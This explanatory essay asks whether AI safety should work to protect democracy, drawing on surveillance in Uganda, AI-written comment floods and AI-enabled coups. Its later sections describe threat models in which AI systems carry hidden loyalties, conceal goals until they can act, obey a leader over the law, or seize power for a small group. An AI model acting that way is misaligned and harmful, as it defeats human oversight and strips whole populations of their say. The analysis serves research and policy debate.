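# Protecting democracy from AI-driven threats: should it be a priority of AI safety?

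## The question and its terms

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Most of its work so far has focused on how individual models behave (whether they are reliable, whether they refuse dangerous requests) and on whether very capable systems might escape human control. Some researchers now think the field should also defend elections and democratic institutions against threats from AI. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes a version of that case. Others regard such work as ordinary politics, perhaps worth doing but a distraction from the field's purpose. Still others worry that steps towards safer AI could themselves weaken democracy.

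### A case from Uganda

In 2019 Ugandan police confirmed that the government had paid at least $126 million for a national camera system with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei. Police said the system would cut violent crime. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, called it "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", the South China Morning Post reported. In November 2020 the authorities arrested two candidates who hoped to end President Yoweri Museveni's 34-year rule. Protests followed, and more than 50 people died. Police arrested more than 836 suspects and confirmed that the cameras had helped to find some of them, according to *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a press report in the AI Incident Database. Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026, according to *Uganda police deny arresting opposition candidate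 amid clash over election credibility*, a report by the legal news service JURIST.

It is hard to say how much the cameras contributed to this. The police have denied using Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, BusinessDay reported, and the government had more direct ways to suppress the opposition. Human Rights Watch (2026) described an internet shutdown two days before the latest vote and cited reports that security officers had beaten and arrested hundreds of people during opposition rallies. But Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a 2026 study of camera systems in 11 African countries, said in an interview with CIVICUS, *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, that Uganda uses its system to identify and follow activists and opposition leaders even after protests have ended. Bencherif (2026), in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, drew a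 broader claim from the same study, that cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise. Wakabi said this only of Mozambique, and attributed it to reports.

Suppose a government that expects to lose an election uses an AI facial recognition system to find its opponents, arrests the organisers among them, and wins. The system identifies people correctly and works as its makers and the police intend, and the police can switch it off at any time. Is this a failure of AI safety?

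One answer is that the AI system worked and the wrong was political, one that the same people would have committed with informers and card files in an earlier century. Another is that the system helped take away a whole population's means of changing its government, which a field devoted to preventing harm from AI can hardly count as a success.

Governments have begun to use general-purpose AI for surveillance, in addition to specialised tools such as facial recognition. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian unit that used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In China, an intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts shrank to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic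 banned the Claude accounts it found. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. But Bencherif, following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argues that the high cost of surveillance used to protect people, since even the KGB never had enough staff to read the reports it collected on Soviet citizens.

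### What the words mean

Democracy here means competitive elections plus the checks that let citizens remove and restrain those in power: independent courts, a legislature that can block the executive, a free press, and the freedom to organise. The definition includes these checks because countries where they are weak, such as Uganda, also hold elections. It is narrower than some definitions. V-Dem, a research institute that rates the world's political systems, uses five principles (electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian), of which this definition roughly covers the first two.

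Democracy is declining by V-Dem's ratings. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 and finds that the level of democracy for the average person has fallen back to where it was in 1978. Only 7% of people live in liberal democracies, the category with the strongest checks, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, has dropped out of that category for the first time in over 50 years. These figures do not measure how much AI has contributed to the decline. Political scientists use the term "democratic backsliding" when those in office gradually weaken elections, courts, the press and other checks.

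Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They are called general-purpose because one system can write software, summarise a court ruling and translate Persian.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers' and users' intentions can conflict. In the Iranian case, Claude did what its user wanted while the user broke the developer's rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, also allows a broader definition, in which the intentions and values that count may be those of a community or of society as a whole. By that definition, the Ugandan cameras look much less aligned than they do if only the police's intentions count.

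Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. People worry about it most with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions, even though no system breaks free. Neither form occurred in Uganda. As far as anyone has shown, the cameras did what their operators wanted and remained under their control.

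### Three families of threat

Surveillance of opponents is only one way AI might harm a democracy. The threats researchers discuss fall into three overlapping groups.

**Influence on voters.** AI can change what citizens believe or whether they vote. In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received robocalls in which a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November. This is harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour. AI can also influence voters without anyone trying to manipulate them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that chatbots may harden users' views by agreeing with them, and that public debate may narrow as millions of people consult similar models.

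**Seizure or entrenchment of power.** On the opposition's account, Uganda is a case of entrenchment, in which leaders use AI to stay in office. AI might also help a small group seize power. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of military AI systems that obey a head of state instead of the law, which that leader could use to stage a coup. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, whereas an AI-enabled coup would rely on AI in their place. A further worry is lock-in, where a political arrangement becomes practically impossible to reverse.

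**Erosion of institutions.** Here elections and courts may survive in form while they stop doing their work, and it can happen by two routes.

One is overload. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send in demands, institutions turn them into decisions, and the public learns of the results and responds. A million polite, coherent, rule-abiding comments written with AI could swamp an agency that has to read them, and officials can't respond to preferences they can't make out. Checking identities would not solve the problem, because officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it is weak evidence of concern, even if every sender is a real person. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, make the same point about legislators, who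 use their mail to learn which constituents feel strongly about an issue.

The other route is that governments come to depend less on their citizens. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, since such people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. Hadshar argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied the vast majority of public revenue. This is part of a broader process that researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

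Overload and reduced dependence can arise without anyone plotting and without a misaligned AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count both among the risks that remain however well developers align their models.

Opinions differ on which threats are most worrying. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a multi-round survey of experts on European AI governance. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation, 41% about algorithmic discrimination and 32% about economic disruption. Jackson and Woolley's *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) likewise urges readers to look beyond the scares of the 2024 election year to slower dangers, including a concentration of wealth and power that leaves democracy in appearance only.

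### Membership and priority

The question of whether AI safety should protect democracy combines two questions. The first is whether this work is part of AI safety, and the second is whether the field should spend scarce people and money on it. Someone can consistently answer yes to either one and no to the other.

Somebody may agree that the Ugandan case is a safety failure and still want safety researchers to leave it alone, on the ground that human-rights groups, journalists, lawyers and election monitors already work on such cases and know far more about them. 80,000 Hours comes close to this combination on a neighbouring problem. It ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, yet advises most people, for now, to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the subject is young and badly executed plans could backfire. (People who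 are well placed to help get the opposite advice.)

The reverse combination sounds odder but is just as consistent. A funder might regard elections as politics, outside AI safety altogether, but also believe that a government with decayed institutions will never regulate frontier AI competently. That funder might pay for election security because it supports AI safety, without considering it AI safety work.

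For priority there is a standard set of tests. Scale is how large a problem is, neglectedness is how little anyone does about it, and tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how far extra effort helps. In the numerical version of the method the three multiply:

*good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

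The factors on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Because they are multiplied, spending the next dollar on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of it if thousands of people already work on the problem or nothing seems to help.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. 80,000 Hours says that many people in government, law, academia and civil society work on concentrated power in general, but it knows of only a few dozen working on the AI-enabled kind. A funder who asks about threats to democracy therefore sees a crowded field, while one who asks about AI-enabled seizures of power sees an almost empty one. 80,000 Hours rates the problem's scale as potentially very large, since those who gained such power could use AI to keep it. It says it knows little about tractability because so few people have tried anything. These tests rank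 pieces of work regardless of field, so they don't settle whether the work belongs to AI safety.

### Four positions and where they part

The dependence argument is that people can manage frontier-AI risk well only where democratic institutions work. The decay of those institutions would then be a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The direct-harm argument is that losing democracy through AI is itself a catastrophe of the kind AI safety exists to prevent. Holders of the narrow view want AI safety to address only loss of control and mass-casualty harm. Others warn that safety measures can themselves endanger democracy, for instance by giving very few people oversight of the technology.

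These are positions and not camps. A person can accept both the dependence argument and the direct-harm argument, and somebody who fears the political effects of safety measures may or may not hold the narrow view. Their disagreements come down to four points:

- Whether harm to democracy counts as a safety harm. Definitions of AI safety vary, and the Ugandan cameras fall inside some of them and outside others.
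- How far AI has changed elections and political opinion up to now. If the effect is small, the case for acting on the first family of threats rests mostly on forecasts.
- Whether democracies manage dangerous technology better than other governments do. The dependence argument needs the answer to be yes. The direct-harm argument does not.
- Whether safety researchers and funders should work on the problem, given who else already does and what they would have to drop.

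## The argument that managing AI risk depends on working democracies

A person can accept the dependence argument without thinking that elections are a safety matter in themselves. The argument begins with dangers that AI safety already worries about, such as loss of control, and works backwards to the institutions that would have to deal with them. In steps:

1. Managing the risks of frontier AI takes rules that bind developers, agencies that can enforce the rules, information that officials and the public can trust, and leaders whom others can remove if they handle the risks badly.
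2. AI can weaken each of these four things.
3. If managing a risk requires something, protecting that thing is part of managing the risk.
4. So protecting these four things from AI is part of managing frontier AI.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Step 1 would fail if developers reliably made AI safe without outside pressure, or if governments that nobody can remove managed dangerous technology as well as democracies do. Step 2 would fail if institutions coped with the extra strain. Step 3 is a principle about what counts as AI safety, so no observation could refute it. Taken literally, it includes too much, since a regulator of frontier AI also needs literate staff, and nobody thinks primary schools are part of AI safety. The principle is more plausible for democracy because AI both creates the risk and damages the means of managing it, but this doesn't settle how much protecting democracy is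 worth.

Only part of step 1 concerns democracy. Removable leaders are distinctively democratic, and trusted information is at least easier to get where the press is free. But an autocracy can also write strict rules and enforce them harshly, so someone persuaded mainly by the need for rules and enforcement has reason to want capable states, whether or not they are democratic.

### Where the idea came from

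The argument appeared in the research literature shortly before ChatGPT was released. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes its main concept, the risk factor, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or something like a permanent dystopia. His risk factors include conditions that leave people less able to respond to such a catastrophe. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but would give states reasons to build or use weapons that could.

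Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use, far short of superintelligence, could be a risk factor. In one pathway, social media recommender systems, which choose what users see, increase political polarisation. Elected representatives become less willing to compromise, and legislatures then struggle to pass laws on pressing dangers, including existential ones. In another, disinformation erodes trust in democratic institutions, which makes people less likely to cooperate in, for example, a pandemic.

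The two researchers drew their pathways as a graph and warned that any conclusion about the pathways' relative sizes would be "speculative at best". Their tentative ranking gives mixed support to the case for protecting democracy. They ranked rivalry between states as the most important research topic because it affected five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. AI surveillance of citizens affected only one, the risk of a stable repressive regime.

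In the same year Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave safety researchers a reason to take such roundabout pathways seriously. People who analyse industrial accidents used to look for a root cause that set off a chain of events. Many now treat safety as a property of a whole system, managers and regulators included, because causes feed back on each other and accidents seldom have a single origin. If every safety project had to show a direct line to a particular failure, researchers would neglect safety culture, competitive pressure, regulation and the judgement of leaders. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore wrote a questionnaire for researchers that asks about a project's "diffuse effects" as well as its direct ones. They also give a rough formula for risk:

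*risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope*

The multiplication signs only mean that the terms interact. Working institutions can lower the hazard by stopping reckless projects, and they can also raise the ability to cope. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that once people lose control of a powerful system, their ability to cope may be zero. Institutions would have to act on that danger before control is lost.

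Their paper is not about democracy. Its most relevant parts are a hazard they call eroded epistemics, in which misinformation or highly persuasive AI undermines collective decision-making, and a proposal to build AI tools that help political leaders avoid rash decisions in crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such tools might help a dictator just as much. Allowing diffuse effects to count is also generous, because almost any public good affects AI risk diffusely, and the size of the effect is what matters.

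### The size of the effect

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if political institutions work and a 15% chance if they are broken. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that they will be broken. The total chance of catastrophe is then:

*0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%*

Now let AI raise the chance of broken institutions to 40%:

*0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%*

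Doubling the chance of broken institutions has added one percentage point to the risk. The general rule is that the added risk equals the rise in the chance of broken institutions (here 20 points) multiplied by the gap between the two risks of catastrophe (here 5 points). If the rise stays the same and the gap changes, the result changes with it:

| Risk if institutions work | Risk if they are broken | Total when 20% likely to be broken | Total when 40% likely | Added risk |
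|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 10% | 11% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% | 1 point |
| 10% | 30% | 14% | 18% | 4 points |
| 40% | 45% | 41% | 42% | 1 point |

The person in the bottom row thinks AI is far more dangerous but gets the same one point, because the gap is the same. So a high estimate of AI risk doesn't by itself make the dependence argument stronger. The gap could even be negative. If political breakdown scared off investors and slowed AI development, it might make an AI catastrophe less likely.

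Nobody has measured the gap, and it would be hard to measure. The 10% and the 15% must describe the same world with only the institutions changed, but real countries with broken institutions often differ in other ways, such as being poor or at war. The gap also depends on the country. Few countries host frontier developers, so the decay of American institutions could greatly affect whether somebody loses control of a frontier system, while the decay of Uganda's courts, though terrible for Ugandans, probably makes little difference. The dependence argument therefore gives a reason to protect some democracies much more than others, which many people who care about democracy will find uncomfortable.

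In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) gave two reasons to expect dictators to manage AI risk worse than democracies. Dictators face few checks and tend to be overconfident in their own judgment, and they put keeping power ahead of anticipating harm to everyone else. Bengio compared them to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the single explanation that best fits the data. He likened democratic decisions to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all plausible explanations together.

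The comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it, and it describes democracies at their best. Electorates can also become fixed on one story. The case for removable leaders rests on a weaker assumption, that voters, courts or legislators can remove a leader who has made a serious mistake. But removal takes time. Elections come every few years and AI capabilities change within months, so removal helps only with mistakes that people notice early and survive.

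Bengio was also worried about how democracies share AI among themselves. If a single democratic country controlled the most advanced systems and a political upheaval crippled its democracy, all of humanity could be in danger. Bengio proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded largely by governments, that would share their progress and build AI to defend against rogue systems. If one country's democracy fell, the others would have comparable AI. (Bengio added that some safety rules, such as licences for a few laboratories, could themselves concentrate power.)

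Scholars had by then written a good deal about both democratic erosion and the failure of AI governance. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and sorted the large-scale risks they described into 13 categories, including these two. It attributed governance failure to the complexity and speed of AI, while the dependence argument adds democratic erosion as a cause. The review did not assess how plausible the risks were, so its list shows only which ones scholars discuss. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) went further than the dependence argument and named concentration of power as a catastrophic risk in its own right, alongside loss of control and destruction by weak actors.

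### Seven ways to break the loop

The working draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues makes the fullest case for step 2. Borrowing from 1960s political science, they describe government as a loop with three stages, which they call input, processing and feedback. Input includes lawsuits and protests as well as votes and petitions, and feedback must be something people can understand and dispute. The loop can fail even when each stage looks healthy. For example, an agency might collect comments diligently and publish clear decisions that are unrelated to them. The draft therefore focuses mainly on the links between stages. It describes seven failure modes, all of which the authors think are already visible to some degree.

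Three of these threats would persist no matter how well developers aligned their models. One is called *congested bureaucracy*. Filing an appeal or a records request takes effort, which limits filings to a number officials can read. This balance was fragile even before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. AI lets people file requests on this scale with almost no effort.

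*Epistemic flood* is the same imbalance in public debate, where making a plausible claim takes much less effort than checking it. In March 2022 somebody posted a fake video of President Zelenskyy calling on Ukrainians to surrender. The video was poorly made and viewers soon recognized it as fake, but the Ukrainian government still had to divert attention to refuting it in the first weeks of an invasion. An aligned model might refuse to impersonate a president, but it would still write honest material, which journalists and officials also need time to check.

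*Power concentration* is the third problem that alignment does not address. Here it means that governments come to depend less on their citizens. Oil states are a precedent, since they need taxes less and tend to be less accountable. The authors use the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of social power (economic, ideological, military and political) to argue that AI could reduce citizens' leverage in all four at once. In the past, people who lost leverage in one could often push back through another. The argument is largely a forecast, and the authors concede that autonomous military systems are still mostly in development.

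Current alignment methods contribute to another three threats. One is *belief homogenisation*. Training that rewards safe and helpful answers also narrows the range of ideas a model expresses, and many people then draft and think with similar models. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their own stated views towards the model's. Chatbot conversations are private, so a slant in them is harder to notice and correct than a newspaper's, which rivals can attack in public.

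*Belief reinforcement* comes from training models to please their users. The paper is fairly careful here, accepting that earlier fears about online filter bubbles were overstated. It says assistants will harden beliefs across a society only if they displace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory and personalisation become common, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. Whether to call a flattering model a product of alignment or a failure of it is partly a matter of terminology. *Normative centralisation* is the paper's term for a government getting a developer's values along with the model it buys.

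The last of the seven, *unauditable authority*, bears most directly on enforcement. A court can make an official testify about why they denied someone a benefit. If an AI system made the decision, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced it, there may be millions of decisions to review, and trade secrecy may keep investigators out. Regulators investigating an AI company's own conduct would face the same obstacles. Alignment research on how models work internally could help with unreliable explanations, but it would not address the number of decisions or trade secrecy.

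Experiments or past incidents support some of these failure modes, but the further step to a government that can no longer respond to its citizens is inference. The paper seems to acknowledge this, since its first recommendation is to simulate institutions with AI agents to find out, for example, how many comments officials can receive before they can no longer pick out the useful ones. It also recommends that public bodies keep detailed records of decisions made with AI and set thresholds in advance at which more capable AI triggers stricter safeguards. A court that moved from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records and have a human approve each decision.

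### A swamped comment process

The example of public comments is the best test of these claims because nobody in it does anything wrong. Suppose an agency proposes a rule and invites comments, checks identities perfectly, and allows one comment per person. The numbers here are invented. Before AI, 2,000 people write in. Most send a line or two, but 100 send long, specific letters. Staff read those closely, with good reason, since each one took its writer an afternoon.

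With AI, the same 2,000 people write in, and each sends a long, specific letter. Each sender means what their letter says. But staff now have twenty times as much close reading to do, and they can't tell which 100 people would have spent the afternoon writing one without AI. The agency has lost information even though the number of participants hasn't changed.

Participation could also grow because AI has made letters so easy to write. If an agency received a million letters and each took five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 42 years of full-time work for one person. The agency could use AI to sort the letters, but the system's mistakes would then determine who gets a hearing. It could try to reject text written by AI, but detectors are unreliable and the letters are legitimate anyway. It could charge fees or require complicated forms, but this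 would favour organised groups over everyone else.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how the agency collects public input. Participants could vote on short statements instead of submitting essays, or the agency could consult randomly selected panels of citizens. Either option would make fluent writing less important.

American practice fits the example only in part. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, note that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, only the substance of the distinct arguments in them. A million letters making the same twelve points should therefore carry no more weight than twelve good ones. This removes much of the worry about misreading how strongly the public feels. It does not reduce the workload, because a person or a machine still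 has to find those twelve points, along with any point that only one person raised. Marcum and Paine add that comment totals rarely reach six figures, though those that do attract a lot of press.

Real cases so far only partly resemble the example. In June 2025 the air-quality board for Southern California voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances, according to Planning Magazine. A Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech found that more than 20,000 comments against the rule had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. But CiviClick's founder denies using AI in this campaign, Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports, and clean-air advocates want investigators to find out whether anyone stole people's identities. If so, it was a kind of fraud that existed before AI, and better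 identity checks would have helped.

A closer match is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that takes complaints about banks and lenders. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints to the agency had risen fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people filing with AI. That attribution needs firmer support than a short news article. If it is right, the new complaints put the agency under strain, but some presumably come from people who already had real grievances and lacked the time or skill to write them up. In that respect, the agency's input stage is working better than it did.

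Much else would also have to go wrong before a swamped agency led to an AI catastrophe. A future US regulator of frontier AI would probably make many of its rules through this same comment process, and the companies it regulated would have the means and motive to flood it with comments. That might delay a rule by months, which could matter a great deal with a fast-moving technology. But legislators and courts would remain, and the example alone doesn't show that they would fail too.

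### Whether societies will adapt unaided

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider an alternative view, that societies will adjust without any special effort. They associate it with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that complex societies find their balance better through many local adjustments than through central design. Institutions did eventually adapt to the printing press and the internet, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the time available may have shrunk from decades to years. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, they add that AI may concentrate economic gains and so weaken the political organisation that people need to correct problems.

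A small episode from 2026 is some evidence that democratic institutions can adapt. The US government's website for public comments used to let anyone state how many people a comment represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. In July, Marcum and Haddad showed that the count could jump from 310 to more than a million by the next day, as they recount in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026). Reporters had already cited 500,000 comments on a controversial proposal that had drawn about 164,000. By 4 September, the agency that runs the site had stopped asking commenters for this number. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their work prompted the change.

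That took about two months, which suggests that institutional repair doesn't have to take decades. But this repair was easy because it only changed one question on a web form, and it didn't address the harder problem of what a well-written comment now means. The Californian case moved more slowly, with 22 state and local officials asking prosecutors to investigate in March 2026, nine months after the vote, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). The board had already made its decision by then, though an investigation may deter the next campaign.

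The reply about lost capacity is the more important of the two, but the less secure. It claims that harm will build up faster than societies can undo it if AI erodes the capacity for self-correction, and that condition is close to what the argument is meant to establish. The account of agencies under pressure is more persuasive because it shows that adaptation can itself do damage. Fees and difficult forms, for example, would control the flood by keeping poorer citizens out.

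AI tools for officials might do similar harm. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if agencies' incentives stay the same, more capacity may give them better-looking justifications without improving their decisions. For example, an agency could send courteous, well-reasoned replies to a million comments without changing anything in response to them.

"Unaided" is also ambiguous here. People found the flaw in the comment count, tested it and publicised it, and officials may have acted on what they read. Societies adapt because somebody does this sort of work. The objection is a weak reason to think that nobody needs to do it, though it is a better reason to think that people outside AI safety will.

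### Whether good alignment is enough

The other alternative is that sufficiently good alignment would prevent these harms at the source. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that alignment would help with flattery, deceptive content and unreliable explanations. But they argue that even a perfectly aligned model makes it easy to flood a comment process with submissions, and replaces workers whose labour gave them leverage. They also say that the benefits of alignment depend on who sets its objectives and who checks that developers meet them.

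Whether this reply works depends on what alignment means. If it means that a system does what its developer or user intends, the reply succeeds, since each of the 2,000 letter-writers intended to send a good letter and did. On the broader definition, which counts the intentions of a whole society, a defender of alignment can say that an aligned system would notice the flood of letters and hold back. But it is hard to see what the system should do. Refusing to help the two-thousandth citizen after helping the others would be unfair, and no single conversation shows a problem. A developer could combine information across conversations and ration civic letters, but it would then be regulating access to government. Somebody would have to decide whether it may do that, and on what terms, so political institutions are still needed under the broad definition.

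A better version of the objection is that aligned AI could improve the institutions themselves. A system that could read a million letters, find the one new argument and report it accurately would be a better reader than any agency has ever had. The paper's warning about biased sorting applies more to poor systems than to good ones, and AI has been improving quickly. However, officials would still need a way to know that their system was good, and they would still have to want to hear the new argument.

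The authors conclude from this exchange that alignment and healthy institutions are "mutually dependent". The claim is stronger in one direction than the other. Institutions that must supervise AI plainly need technical tools to do so, but a company could align its model in a country with no functioning courts. It would still lack an outside body with the authority to set the objective, check the result and stop a less careful competitor. So the success of alignment across a whole industry may well depend on institutions, even if the technical work does not. Whether those institutions must be democratic is a further question. The authors support the link between weakened institutions and worse management of advanced AI with Acemoglu's economic argument, not a case in which it happened.

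## The argument that AI-enabled seizure of power is itself a catastrophe

Unlike the dependence argument, the direct-harm argument would hold even if democracies regulated frontier AI no better than dictatorships do. Suppose every AI system does what its operators want, and a dozen people use such systems to take over a country, or the world, permanently. Everyone else would then have no say in what happens to them. According to the direct-harm argument, this would be the same kind of catastrophe as losing control to AI, and anyone who works to prevent one has reason to work to prevent the other.

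This argument holds only if AI makes seizing power much easier than it has been, and if the outcome is both terrible and lasting. The last condition is especially important because the world has survived many dictators.

### Why rulers need other people

No dictator can rule alone. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) writes that dictators need censors, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, among others, and that these subordinates shirk, steal, leak and conspire. Able subordinates are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to hire for loyalty over talent, so their states govern badly. Some subordinates also defy the regime in public, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign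 soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the same fact. Because rulers need soldiers, civil servants and workers, those people keep some power. Power today is very unequal, but it is still far from being concentrated in one person. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

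The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it by refusing to take part. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose a coup needs 500 people to follow orders, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that wrecks the plan. The chance that nobody does so is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only five people, the chance is about 95%.

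Human soldiers watch each other when deciding whether to obey, so a wavering regiment may change sides all at once. Copies of an AI model are more alike than the soldiers in any regiment. If one copy would obey an illegal order, thousands of others probably would too. Whether they obey then depends heavily on how a developer trained one model, perhaps years before anyone considered a coup.

Governments have begun to replace officials with AI, or at least to talk about it. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian broadcaster RT, seemed pleased that some of its news anchors do not exist: "They won't get arrested,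 and the police won't search their homes." The worry extends to democracies. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations.

Gunitsky, who developed these ideas with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, doubts that the plan will work. The ruler needs people to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems but can't judge their work. A dictator who uses AI to avoid depending on thousands of unreliable officials therefore comes to depend on a few engineers, whom Gunitsky and Schneier call "digital praetorians" after the guards who installed and overthrew Roman emperors. These engineers could delay an alert by a few hours while a rival marched on the capital. Most autocracies also have to rent their best AI from abroad, so they can lose access to it. In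 June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the controls ended on 30 June.

This gives dictators reason to worry, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else. If a few engineers can bring down a ruler, they can also take the ruler's place, and either way power doesn't return to the wider public. The objection also applies only while AI systems need human engineers. Gunitsky assumes they will "for the foreseeable future", whereas the Forethought report is about AI that could do the engineers' work too.

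### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's April 2025 report considered AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. No such AI existed then, and the authors noted wide disagreement over when it might. They estimated that by 2030 a company could perhaps afford to run millions or billions of copies, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. They identified three risk factors, which can reinforce one another.

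AI systems can end up loyal to an institution's leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. In another, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, because managers think further ethical limits would slow it down. Both decisions look like ordinary product choices, but either one produces a system that would help a leader who later wanted more power than the law allows.

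**AI with hidden loyalties.** Someone with enough access to an AI system's development might make the system secretly favour one person while appearing to serve its users and obey the law. It would work much like a human spy, except that one compromised system could supply an entire workforce. The paper cites demonstration models, already built by researchers, that conceal a goal until they can act on it. It suggests that testers might miss a hidden loyalty in a military system, particularly if its developer were technically far ahead of the people checking it. The demonstrations show that concealment is possible, but not that anyone could keep such a loyalty hidden through years of use in an army.

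Exclusive access to the most powerful AI could let a few executives or officials seize power. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how a small lead in AI could become a large one. The leading American companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI made research ten times faster (an invented figure), a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The leader might then have AI that neither governments nor rival companies could defend against. It could sell that AI to the military, which would come to rely on it, or keep it private and use it to develop weapons. Coup plotters may not need to be stronger than a whole army. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other units didn't intervene.

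The authors present these dangers as close relatives of the one that AI safety has studied most. One of them, introducing the report on the forum LessWrong in *AI-enabled coups*, compared the two step by step:

| AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|
| Developers build superhuman AI | Developers build superhuman AI |
| The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

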